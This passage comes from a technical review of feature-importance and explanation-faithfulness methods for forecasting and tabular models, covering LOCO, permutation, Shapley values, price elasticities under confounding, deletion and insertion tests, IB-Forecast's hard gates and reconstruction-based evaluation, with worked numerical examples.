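Bladen and colleagues work this out for any number of equally correlated inputs. Each input is an independent signal plus Δ times the sum of the others' signals, and they take square roots of the scores. With six inputs and coefficients of 1, raising Δ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the retraining score from 1 to about 0.55. The shuffling score rises from 1.41 to 2.12, but only because the inputs also become more variable. The retraining formula rests on a conjecture about how the remaining coefficients absorb the missing input. The conjecture holds, since the same formula follows from Verdinelli and Wasserman's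 linear result. In simulations by Bladen and colleagues, random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, roughly followed both formulas. Bladen and colleagues leave time series to future work.

Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will read a low LOCO score as proof that the outcome does not depend on the input. They consider two corrections. One divides the score by the variance of the part of the input that the other inputs can't predict, which gives β² in a linear model. The other, decorrelated LOCO, is the score the input would have if it kept its own distribution but were independent of the other inputs. This removes the effect of correlation entirely, but the analyst has to estimate outcomes for combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur. For this reason, decorrelated LOCO is much too low in one of their simulations, where the data include both an input and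 its approximate square. Neither correction works when two inputs are identical, because the first divides zero by zero and the second needs combinations that never appear in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the importance of such an input can't be estimated, and they prefer saying so to calling it zero.

Shapley values don't solve the problem either. In the example with two identical inputs, knowing either one lowers the best possible error from 5 to 1, and the Shapley method splits this reduction of 4 equally, so each input gets 2. With ten identical inputs, each would get only 0.4. The two inputs would also get equal shares if the outcome depended on x1 alone and x2 were merely a copy. Verdinelli and Wasserman reject claims that this equal split deals with correlation, and they recommend the first correction to LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice.

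Estimating LOCO with a flexible model adds further error. In a simulation with 21 correlated inputs, standard random forests underestimated the importance of one input, whose coefficient was 5, and the underestimate grew as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then fitting the forest to the residuals largely fixed this. It is also hard to construct valid confidence intervals for scores close to zero, so Verdinelli and Wasserman deliberately widen them.

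For correlated inputs, they suggest computing LOCO for one input, adding the input most correlated with it, computing LOCO for the pair, and continuing to grow the group this way. The true score cannot fall as the group grows. If it jumps when an input is added, the model had been able to use that input in place of those already in the group, and vice versa.

### Forecasts for impossible data

Shuffling one of two correlated inputs also creates combinations that the model has never seen. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. They argue that the scores then depend on how the model extrapolates, which can't be judged from its accuracy on real data. They developed this objection further with Zhou in a 2021 journal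 version.

They tested this on simulated data with ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + noise

With 2,000 cases and independent inputs, shuffling ranked the inputs correctly for a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network. Hooker and Mentch then gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9. The linear model's ranking stayed the same, but for the forest and the neural network, shuffling now ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. It often also ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient.

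A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 is irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. Nearly all the data lie along a diagonal, where both inputs are low or both are high. Shuffling x2 produces cases with a low x1 and a high x2. A decision tree has no data there, so it uses the average outcome from one end of the diagonal, depending on which input it split on. Some trees therefore forecast a high outcome because x2 is high, which makes x2 look important. Neural networks' forecasts away from the data vary widely from one training run to the next, and this variation also adds to the score.

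More data helped when the correlation was weak. At a correlation of 0.9, the two inputs still ranked too high even with 5,000 cases.

Ablation and elasticities, like shuffling, can require the model to extrapolate. DynAttn's ablation sets one input to its mean and leaves related inputs unchanged, though they may be at record levels. Calculating an elasticity can involve raising this week's price while holding a closely related price fixed. A small shock usually stays closer to the data than a shuffled value does, but it can still produce an unusual combination if the two inputs normally move together almost exactly.

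Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model, or drawing new values of an input that fit the other inputs. In their simulation, four variants of these two ideas gave nearly the same ranking, with x1 and x2 now below x3, x4 and x5. They compared shuffling with retraining on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature was among the more important of the 14 inputs when they shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on shuffled temperatures. An analyst choosing inputs by shuffling alone might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which retraining ranked higher.

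In April 2026, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, proposed a way to draw suitable values without retraining. For each input, the method

1. converts all the inputs to a bell-shaped scale according to their ranks,
2. predicts the input from the others,
3. shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions, and
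4. converts the results back to the original scale.

If temperature and season are inputs, a January day then gets a different temperature that is still plausible for January. A second version replaces the prediction and shuffling steps with knockoffs, artificial inputs built to have the same correlations as the real ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input simulation and calculated the true scores. The true score of x1 is 0.167 with independent inputs and 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9, while that of x3 stays at roughly 0.17. Both versions came close to these values for the linear model and the neural network, but varied more for the random forest. Two other indices, based on accumulated local effects, did worse. One was far from the true scores, and the other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3.

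The effect on real data can be large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to a well-known set of Boston house values. Shuffling a zoning input raised the mean squared error by about 220, although always forecasting the average value gives an error of only about 84. The increase was 0.72 with the restricted shuffle and 54 with knockoffs. Shuffling also inflated the neural network's two top scores, but it affected the random forest much less.

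Two remedies whose results differ by a factor of 75 can't both be close to the truth. Both come with a proof that the new values follow the distribution of the data, but the proof assumes a Gaussian copula, meaning that the inputs are jointly bell-shaped after the conversion in step 1. Many forecasting inputs don't meet this assumption. Temperature, for example, rises and then falls as the month number increases, and a Gaussian copula can't represent that pattern. The prediction step may still capture it, but the proof no longer applies.

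The restricted shuffle also changes what the score measures. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model, the ordinary shuffle gives twice the decorrelated LOCO score (before that score is divided by the input's variance), while the restricted shuffle gives twice the ordinary LOCO score. When the inputs are identical, x2 allows only the current value of x1, so the restricted shuffle gives x1 a score of zero in all four models of the first table. To measure how heavily the model 2x1 relies on x1, an analyst still has to break the link between the inputs and accept the extrapolation.

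### Why the size of a gate is partly arbitrary

A gate can change even when the forecasts, and every score calculated from them, stay the same. DynAttn multiplies a standardised input z by its gate g, and the encoder then multiplies the result by learned weights. For one such weight w, the input contributes

w × g × z

An input z with a gate of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.4z, the same as with a gate of 0.4 and a weight of 1. Halving the gate and doubling all the weights that multiply the gated input therefore leaves every forecast unchanged, regardless of the later layers. Ablation importance and elasticity also stay the same, because they depend only on forecasts.

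Training chooses among these equivalent models mainly through the penalties. If the loss penalises the gates but not the weights, training can always lower it by halving a gate and doubling the weights, so the gate shrinks until training stops. A penalty on the squared weights ends this. Suppose the forecasts need the product of gate and weight to equal m. With a penalty of λ on the gate and κ (kappa) on the squared weight, training minimises

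λg + κ(m / g)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = (2κm² / λ)^(1/3)

Raising λ eightfold would halve the gate even if the model made the same forecasts. An input that enters twice as strongly has a gate only 59% larger, or 41% larger if the gate penalty is on g² instead. DynAttn's elastic net mixes the two penalties, so the ratio of two gates has no fixed meaning even within one model.

A gate of exactly zero shuts an input out, but the input may still carry useful information that reaches the model through another input that nearly duplicates it. An input with a small gate and large weights could strongly affect the forecast but be left off DynAttn's shortlist for ablation importance and elasticity.

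### When an elasticity equals the driver effect

The problems so far concern the model. Confounding adds a gap between the model's price response and that of real customers. The size of the gap in the linear example from Hong and colleagues follows from its two equations:

log q = β log p + ξ + ε

log p = −δξ + ν

Here ξ is again the unrecorded demand. The best-fitting slope is the covariance (Cov) of log sales and log price, divided by the variance of log price. Substituting the sales equation gives

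slope = Cov(β log p + ξ + ε, log p) / Var(log p) = β + Cov(ξ, log p) / Var(log p)

The noise ε drops out because it is unrelated to the price. By the pricing equation, Cov(ξ, log p) is −δ Var(ξ), so the slope is

β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

The pricing equation also gives Var(log p) = δ² Var(ξ) + Var(ν), where ν stands for price changes that have nothing to do with demand. With a true β of −2 and Var(ξ) = 1, four shops would produce these models:

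| δ | Var(ν) | Var(log p) | Fitted slope | Forecast change in sales after a 10% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −2 | −17% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | −3 | −25% |
| −0.3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | −1 | −9% |
| −0.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | +1 | +10% |

Customers respond identically in all four shops, and sales really fall by 17%. The model for δ = 0.3 exaggerates the effect of price, like the earlier model with a slope of −2.5. The shops with δ = −0.3 raise prices when demand is high. If they also change prices often for unrelated reasons, the model merely underestimates the effect. If nearly all price changes follow demand, the model forecasts that a higher price will raise sales. An elasticity of +1 would faithfully describe this model.

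Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, describe a railway whose staff charge more for trains they expect to be popular. For some trains, two flexible models fitted to the railway's records forecast higher demand after a price rise.

An elasticity equals the driver effect if the inputs include every common cause of the driver and the outcome, the driver still varies when those inputs are fixed, and the model has accurately learned how the outcome responds to that variation. Unless prices change at random, arguing that no common cause is missing requires knowing how the company sets them. The railway has about thirty possible prices, but similar trains usually sell at only a few of them. Crasson and colleagues point out that no method can learn the effect of the other prices without further assumptions.

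The change in the inputs also has to match the real action. Suppose sales follow

log q(this week) = −2 log p(this week) + 0.5 log q(last week)

Raising this week's price while holding last week's sales fixed gives an elasticity of −2. But if the price stays higher, lower sales in one week also reduce sales in the next, and the total effect grows to −2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = −4. The first figure therefore misses half of the effect. DynAttn's lasting shock has the same limitation because it leaves past deaths unchanged, so it omits any effect that works through earlier violence.

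### Regularisation bias

A model can get the driver effect wrong even if the data record every confounder. Most flexible models use regularisation, which limits their complexity, for instance by penalising large weights. Regularisation usually improves forecasts, but it can shift the effect of one input onto another.

Suppose that season, s, is the only thing that affects both price and sales, and that it is recorded:

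log q = −2 log p + 3s + noise

log p = s + ν

Season and the noise each have variance 1, and ν has variance only 0.01, so price and season are almost the same. With plenty of data and no penalty, a linear model recovers the true coefficients, −2 for price and 3 for season. If 0.05 times the sum of the squared coefficients is added to the mean squared error, the coefficients that minimize the total are +0.26 for price and +0.71 for season. The price effect now has the wrong sign, yet the mean squared error of the forecasts rises only from 1 to about 1.05.

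This happens because the data mostly determine the sum of the two coefficients, which is 1. Before multiplication by 0.05, the penalty is (−2)² + 3² = 13 for the true pair and less than 0.6 for the fitted pair. Only the rare weeks when price departs from its seasonal level could show which pair is right, and they contribute little to the total error, so choosing the penalty by forecast accuracy gives only weak protection. Crasson and colleagues note that neural networks can have this bias without an explicit penalty, because the training process favours some solutions over others.

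Their remedy, orthogonal learning, first builds one model that predicts sales from the recorded conditions without the price, and another that predicts the price from the same conditions. It then relates the two sets of prediction errors:

sales − predicted sales = effect × (price − predicted price) + noise

In the example, the price errors are ν and the sales errors are −2ν + noise, so the slope between them is −2. The final step uses only the price changes that season can't explain. Small mistakes in the first two models matter less than they would in an ordinary forecast because they enter the error bound for the estimated effect only as squares, so a mistake of 0.1 becomes 0.01.

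The method still needs enough independent price changes. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for ν and 1 for the noise, the standard error of the effect is about 10 / √n, where n is the number of weeks. That is 1.0 with 100 weeks and 0.1 with 10,000. Orthogonal learning also can't remove the influence of an unrecorded confounder, because predictions from the recorded conditions leave that influence in both sets of errors.

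### Can a flat list of scores explain a time-series model?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) argues that the usual scores can't faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole. It calls a method "flat" if the method scores each input at each time without accounting for the other inputs, or if it uses gradients, the slopes of the forecast. A faithful explanation, according to the paper, has to recover a graph of the model's dependencies. In this graph, an input has an arrow to the forecast only if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known.

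The paper derives two requirements from this. An input without an arrow must get a score of zero, and two models that agree on all data that can occur must get the same scores.

The argument about arrows uses the values of one series in two months, x1 and x2, where, for example, x2 = 0.5x1 + noise. One model's forecast is x2 and the other's is x2 − x1, so only the second uses x1 and has an arrow from it. Suppose we score x1 by how much knowing it alone helps predict the forecast. When x1 rises by 1, the expected forecast rises by 0.5 in the first model and falls by 0.5 in the second. These changes are the same size, so no cut-off on the score can separate the model that uses x1 from the one that doesn't.

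This proof is correct for that kind of score, but it doesn't cover methods that change x1 while holding x2 fixed. Ablation importance and elasticity both do this, and both are zero for x1 in the first model and nonzero in the second. The paper's experiment includes a similar method, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. It gave x1 a score of 0.00 when the model didn't use x1 and 0.42 when it did. This contradicts the paper's theorem that Shapley values must give x1 a nonzero score even when the model doesn't use it, at least for the version that KernelSHAP calculates.

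The requirement about models that agree on all possible data is based on a case where x2 is always exactly δ times x1. One model forecasts βx2, and another forecasts βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1). The extra term is always zero, so the two models agree on every case that can occur. But the gradient of the second model with respect to x1 is −γδ, and all eight gradient and perturbation methods in the experiment gave x1 a nonzero score. The paper counts these scores as errors because x1 has no arrow.

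By the same definition, however, x2 has no arrow either, because x1 determines it. The graph then has no arrows, although the forecast depends entirely on the two inputs. The same problem arises with the identical price columns, where retraining gives each column a score of zero. The definition also assumes that the forecasts for all other horizons are known. If the forecasts for weeks 1 and 2 both rise in a straight line with an input, then the week-2 forecast and the other inputs reveal the input's value, and its arrow to week 1 disappears. Under this definition, a faithful explanation of most models with several horizons would have to leave out inputs that they clearly use.

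Two models that agree on past data may still need different explanations, because they calculate their forecasts differently and would respond differently if x1 and x2 stopped moving together. That matters to anyone who plans to change one of these inputs. The paper's favoured alternatives, which replace an input with values that fit the others, have the opposite weakness. Two of the three gave x1 a score of 0.00 in a model that uses it, and the third gave it 0.01. The paper also proposes a larger table with a score for every combination of input variable, forecast variable and lag, but it leaves open how to calculate scores that meet its requirements.

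A more limited version of the claim is true for a simpler reason. Let d be +1 in weeks with a discount and −1 in other weeks, and let s be +1 in flu season and −1 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Compare two models that forecast sales relative to the average:

forecast A = d + s

forecast B = d × s

Suppose each model predicts its own shop's sales perfectly. Setting either input to its mean of 0 then raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1 in both models. The models therefore get identical scores, even though a discount always raises sales in shop A, while in shop B it raises them in flu season and lowers them the rest of the year. Removing both inputs together distinguishes the models, because the error rises to 2 for A but only to 1 for B. Plotting the effect of a discount separately for each season shows how they differ.

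## Tests of whether explanations match what a forecasting model uses

If an explanation ranks a model's inputs correctly, changing the top-ranked ones should move the forecast more than changing the others. Deletion and insertion tests check this on a fitted model. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the inputs with neutral values one after another, starting with the top-ranked, and records how far the forecast has moved after each step. In an insertion test, the analyst starts with every input at its neutral value, restores them in the same order, and records how far the forecast still is from the original after each step.

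Suppose a model starts from 10 boxes and three inputs add 6, 3 and 1, for a forecast of 20. Deleting them in that order moves the forecast by a total of 6, then 9, then 10 boxes. Deleting them in random order moves it by 3.3, 6.7 and 10 on average. The usual score is the gap between these two curves. Insertion, which restores deleted inputs in the same order, gives the same gap here, but the two tests can differ when inputs duplicate each other. Deleting one of two identical price columns may barely change the forecast, while restoring one after both are deleted may bring it most of the way back.

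### A deletion test on grocery sales

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran both tests on a neural network that forecasts sales for an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The network covers 174,685 series, each for one item in one store, and uses 90 days of sales and promotion records to forecast the next 16 days. Kechyn ran the tests on 30 randomly chosen series. The mean deletion gap was 0.217 and the mean insertion gap was 0.271. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large.

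The gaps varied widely across series, however, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If they followed a bell curve, the ranking would do worse than a random order for nearly one series in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion. The averages therefore support the method across the chain, but a store manager can't rely on them for one particular item.

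It is also unclear whether the tests apply to the explanations that Kechyn proposes. For those, the analyst reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order, such as season, recent trend and promotion, and credits each group with the change it causes. The credits add up to the forecast whatever the order, but a group's share depends on when it is revealed, as in the earlier example of price and season. The deletion and insertion tests need a ranking of single days, which seems to come from a separate calculation of approximate Shapley values. Kechyn had rejected adding up such values to get the credit for each group.

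Kechyn also asked how much the network relies on promotions. For 40 series with promotions on 15 to 85% of days, he divided the average size of the scores on promotion days by their average size on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, and about 20% of the series had a ratio above 2. He concludes that promotions contribute little to most forecasts.

The ratio is weak evidence for that. Suppose a linear model adds w to the forecast for each promotion day, and half of the days in the baseline data have promotions. The Shapley value of the promotion input is then w/2 on a promotion day and −w/2 on any other day, so the ratio is 1 however large w is. Retraining gives better evidence. A network trained without the records of past promotions had an error of 0.6137, against 0.6102 with them, so the records reduced the error by only about 0.6%.

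### Harder comparisons than a random order

Beating a random order is weak evidence that an explanation matches what the model uses. Recent days usually matter most in a sales forecast, so a list that always ranked the latest days first would probably pass, even if it were made without examining the model.

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) tested explanations of forecasts from MOMENT, a pretrained model. They ranked the 128 most recent time steps, deleted the top-ranked ones by replacing them with the dataset's mean, and compared the change in the forecast with the changes from deleting random and bottom-ranked steps. On ETTh1, a public dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer in China, deleting steps in the order of the model's attention weights scored 0.229, twice the 0.115 of a random ranking. But deleting the steps with the lowest attention scored about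 0.316. A comparison with random deletions alone would have made the attention weights look informative, even though their ranking was roughly backwards.

Li and colleagues' own method passed for 99% of the forecast horizons on ETTh1 and 96% on a weather dataset, while random rankings passed for 14% and 7%. The method measures how much the model's internal summary changes as the input window moves forward, and keeps a running total of these changes across time steps. In the printed formula the changes can't be negative, so the scores can only rise along the window, and the ranking is the same for every model and dataset. In the published example, the most recent steps score highest, so ranking time steps by recency alone would apparently have passed too.

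Other researchers have used stricter controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) ranks the inputs to an Earth-system model and compares that ranking with a random order and with an order based on the size of the input values, which requires no knowledge of the model. *Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting* (2026) studies a model that adjusts its forecasts using learned typical patterns. The paper compares the effect of removing one pattern's contribution with that of a random change of the same size. On one benchmark, the random changes raised the error more on average than the removals did for all four weather variables tested. Without this control, any increase in error after a removal might have seemed to confirm the explanation.

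### What replaces a deleted input

The result of a deletion test also depends on the neutral value that replaces the deleted input. Suppose a model is 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = 5. If the neutral value is zero, deleting a changes the forecast by 6 and deleting b changes it by 5, so a should rank first. If the neutral values are the inputs' averages, say 2 for a and 1 for b, the changes are 2 and 4, so b should rank first even though the model is the same.

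*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found this instability in image recognition. It scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images, and their ranking changed depending on which values replaced the deleted pixels.

The most direct evidence from forecasting comes from *TempShap* by Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026). They calculate a Shapley value for each combination of variable and time step, based on how much it reduces the error. They compared the resulting rankings with those of PAX-TS, a method by Kreuzer and colleagues that slightly changes parts of the input. The comparison covered three training runs for each of three kinds of model on each of three datasets, or 27 in total.

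When Zhao and colleagues replaced deleted values with the training mean, the Shapley ranking won 24 of the 27 runs. When they kept the same models and rankings but filled each gap with an estimate from the remaining values, it won only 3. The estimates were poor for some deletions on ETTh1, but Shapley rankings also lost most comparisons on the other two datasets.

The second kind of deletion, like the lag replacement of Cardenas and colleagues, removes only the information in a value that the other values lack. If an analyst deletes the noon temperature, the readings at 11 and 1 o'clock still provide most of the same information.

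### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations list a few important inputs instead of ranking them all. Two measures from natural language processing test such a list. Comprehensiveness is the change in the output when the analyst deletes the listed inputs, and a large change supports the list. Sufficiency is the change when the analyst keeps only the listed inputs, so a small value supports the list, despite the measure's name.

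The two can disagree. Suppose a shop's model forecasts 10 boxes in an ordinary week, 14 in flu season, 11 with a promotion and 20 with both. It can recognise flu season from either the calendar or the health authority's reports. In a flu week with a promotion, two explanations might each name one input:

| Input named | Change when deleted | Change when kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 6 | 9 |
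| Calendar | 0 | 6 |

The promotion scores better on comprehensiveness, and the calendar scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can disagree in this way, and that each can also disagree with a third, called infidelity. They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims about the model, so people have to choose a measure that suits their purpose. A manager who wants to know what would happen without the promotion needs comprehensiveness.

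### IB-Forecast and its hard gates

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built a model, IB-Forecast, to do well on both measures. DynAttn has continuous gates that stay the same for all of a country's forecasts. IB-Forecast's gates are hard, meaning that each is either 0 or 1, and the model sets them anew for every window. For each forecast, it

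1. subtracts each variable's mean over the window and divides by its standard deviation,
2. subtracts a learned daily profile, which leaves the deviations from the usual pattern,
3. cuts the deviations into patches of 12 readings and gives each patch a probability,
4. keeps the patches whose probability is above one half and sets the others to zero, and
5. forecasts future deviations from the patches it kept, then adds back the profile and restores the original scale.

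A window of 96 hours and seven variables has 56 patches. During training, a penalty keeps the average probability near a target the user chooses, here 20%. On ETTh1, the trained model opened 13.9% of the gates, or about eight patches per window. Zheng and colleagues report forecast errors close to those of leading flexible models on most datasets.

Hard gates avoid the arbitrary scale of DynAttn's gates, because a gate of 1 can't shrink while later weights grow. But patches with closed gates can still affect the forecast. The network that sets the gates takes every patch as input, so a change in a closed patch can open or close the gates of other patches. The mean and standard deviation in step 1 also come from the whole window, including the closed patches.

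Zheng and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on 1,024 test windows per dataset. They divided both by the change in the forecast from deleting all inputs, then subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a fidelity score. Each explanation could list no more inputs than IB-Forecast's mask, the set of open gates, selected for the same window.

| Explanation | Model it explains | Comprehensiveness, ETTh1 | Sufficiency, ETTh1 | Score, ETTh1 | Score, Weather |
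|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mask | IB-Forecast | 1.019 | 0.069 | 0.950 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.991 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.703 |
| Random list | IB-Forecast | 0.261 | 0.943 | −0.682 | −0.591 |
| Linear weights | DLinear | 0.588 | 0.201 | 0.387 | 0.838 |
| Patch contributions | PatchDecomp | 0.186 | 0.398 | −0.211 | 0.408 |
| Attention and selection weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.798 | 2.276 | −1.478 | 0.420 |

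Occlusion deletes one patch at a time and ranks the patches by how much the forecast changes. It explains the same model as the mask, so the two can be compared fairly directly, and the mask does moderately better. The methods in the last three rows explain other models, so their scores depend on those models as well as on the explanations.

DLinear forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past ones, so its explanation is exact, yet it scores only 0.387 on ETTh1. To see how this can happen, suppose a simpler model's forecast is the plain average of 96 past values, all equally far above the neutral value. A list of 12 values covers an eighth of the calculation. Deleting them moves the forecast 0.125 of the way to the neutral value, and keeping only them leaves it 0.875 of that distance from the original forecast, for a score of 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75. No other list of 12 would do better.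 The score is low because the forecast depends on many inputs, even though the weights describe the calculation exactly. On Weather, where a short list captures most of DLinear's calculation, DLinear scores 0.838, close to IB-Forecast's 0.848.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer has a more serious problem. Its sufficiency on ETTh1 was 2.276, so keeping only its top-ranked inputs left the forecast more than twice as far from the original as deleting every input did. Zheng and colleagues ranked the inputs by multiplying the model's attention weights by its variable-selection weights, and this product is evidently a poor guide to which inputs can reproduce the forecast.

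The test also favours IB-Forecast in how it defines a deleted input. For IB-Forecast, deletion resets a patch to the learned daily profile at the window's own level, exactly as a closed gate does, and the model was trained on such patches throughout. For other models, deletion replaces the patch with the profile or the window's mean. A model trained only on complete windows may respond unpredictably to long artificial stretches, which may account for some of the Temporal Fusion Transformer's bad score.

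Zheng and colleagues also replaced the hard gates with soft ones, which let a fraction of each patch through. The forecasts on ETTh1 became slightly more accurate, but the fidelity score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. With soft gates, many small weights can add up to a large share of the total. If eight patches have gates of 0.9 and the other 48 have gates of 0.1, the top eight have a total weight of 7.2 and the rest 4.8, so a list of the top eight leaves out 40% of the total. The same can happen with other continuous gates, such as DynAttn's.

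A model can also score highly without giving a useful explanation. Without the penalty that limits the number of open gates, the model opened all of them and scored a perfect 1.0, because a list of every input omits nothing. Removing the daily profile also raised the score, from 0.96 to nearly 1.0, but the mean squared error rose by 10%.

### Tests with planted drivers

Nobody knows for certain which readings in a real dataset determine the outcome. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating data in which they choose which readings determine the outcome, then checking whether the explanation identifies those readings. This test doesn't delete any readings, so it needs no replacement values.

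Zheng and colleagues generated 96-step windows of four variables, with the next 24 steps as the outcome. Each variable had a daily cycle, random waves that did not affect the outcome, and a 50% chance of containing a driver. The driver was a six-step bump in one version of the data and a 24-step ramp in another. In a third version, they used the bump and added a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy elsewhere in the same variable that helps predict the outcome but does not cause it.

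They scored each explanation by the probability that a randomly chosen planted position ranks above a randomly chosen other position. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Planted driver | IB-Forecast's mask | PatchDecomp | Occlusion | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.549 |
| Bump with decoy | 0.878 | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.493 |
| Ramp | 0.689 | 0.554 | 0.650 | 0.515 |

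The Temporal Fusion Transformer does little better than guessing on any of the three. IB-Forecast's lead over PatchDecomp and occlusion is very small on the simple bump and larger on the other two. IB-Forecast also tends to select extra patches around the driver. Its mask scored 0.471 on a separate measure of precision for the bump, compared with 0.755 for PatchDecomp.

The decoy result depends on a setting called β, the strength of a penalty that pulls each gate's probability towards a chosen value. Zheng and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in this test. With a β of 0.02, the score on the decoy data fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, far below chance, because the model selected the decoy instead of the real driver. But they used 0.02 for seven of their eight real datasets, so the synthetic test gives little reason to think that the masks on real data avoid decoys.

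It also shows a weakness of planted drivers as a test of faithfulness. A low score can come from a bad explanation or from a good explanation of a model that did not learn the process that generated the data. A model with a β of 0.02 uses the decoy, and its mask correctly shows this, but the mask scores very low because the score compares it with that process.

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, discusses the assumption that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if that feature is the only useful information. The assumption fails if the generated data contain another clue. For example, adding a bump also raises the average of the series, so a model may use the average and ignore the bump's position. Zheng and colleagues prevented this by giving every planted pattern an average of zero. Baer's package is for classification, but tests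 of forecasting models need the same care.

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) calculates the correct Shapley values from the formula that generated the data and compares them with those of a trained model. Most agree, but the effect of the month is much too weak in the trained model's values. Again, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the model learned a weak effect or the explanation understated a strong one.

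Purely artificial data may also be simpler than real series, so *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) adds artificial anomalies to real demand records. It scores only how the explanations change once the anomalies are added, which reduces the effect of unknown influences in the original records on the score.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

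Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that doesn't rank inputs at all. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For a partial dependence plot, they read off the height of each input's curve, measured from its average, and add the readings to the model's average prediction:

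rebuilt prediction = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

Selbæk and Hammer then compare the rebuilt predictions with the model's own on new cases. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average. Shapley values apply to individual cases, so they first average them over cases with similar input values to obtain curves.

They prove that when the inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the closest additive approximation to the model. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The curve for x₁ is x₁, because x₂ averages to zero, and likewise for x₂. The sum of the curves is x₁ + x₂, which captures two thirds of the model's variance. The remaining third comes from the interaction x₁x₂, which no sum of separate curves could capture.

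The theorem fails when inputs depend on each other. If the model is x₁x₂ and the two inputs are always equal, with an average of zero, its predictions are x₁², which a single curve could reproduce perfectly. But partial dependence pairs each value of x₁ with every recorded value of x₂ and averages the model's predictions, which gives zero each time. The same happens for x₂, so both curves are flat and the reconstruction scores 0.

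Selbæk and Hammer confirmed this pattern in simulations. The theorem implies that giving each curve its own multiplier can't improve the reconstruction if the inputs are independent, and in that case multipliers changed R² by less than half a per cent for three of four model types. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.85, multipliers improved R² by 59% for a neural network but only 4% for a random forest. This may be because neural networks give more extreme predictions for unfamiliar combinations of inputs, but Selbæk and Hammer did not test this.

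The best explanation method also differed between simulated and real data. Partial dependence slightly outperformed Shapley values on each of the five simulated designs with independent inputs, but on 13 real datasets the Shapley curves averaged an R² of 0.80, against 0.70 for partial dependence. All of these datasets are tabular, with separate cases such as houses or patients, and Selbæk and Hammer did not test forecasting models. Neighbouring values in a time series are usually strongly related, so the theorem's condition will rarely hold for forecasts with many lagged inputs.

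Reconstruction scores should also be compared with a strong baseline. Selbæk and Hammer built curves without any explanation method by averaging the model's predictions over cases with similar values of one input. With fitted multipliers, these curves reached an average R² of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for Shapley values and 0.81 for partial dependence. Most of the score could therefore be obtained from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

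In the same study, Selbæk and Hammer tested the quality measures by deliberately damaging explanations. They either added noise to the curves or shuffled the heights along each curve, then recorded how often each measure rated the intact version as better (chance would be 50%).

| Quality measure | Correct, averaged over all damage | Correct, shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98% | 99.8% |
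| Rebuilt predictions | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | 32% | 28% |

Faithfulness correlation is a removal test that sets random groups of inputs to their means and checks whether the prediction changes by about as much as expected from the explanation's scores for those inputs. Its success shows that removal tests can detect badly damaged explanations, at least in tabular data. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes after a tiny change in the inputs.

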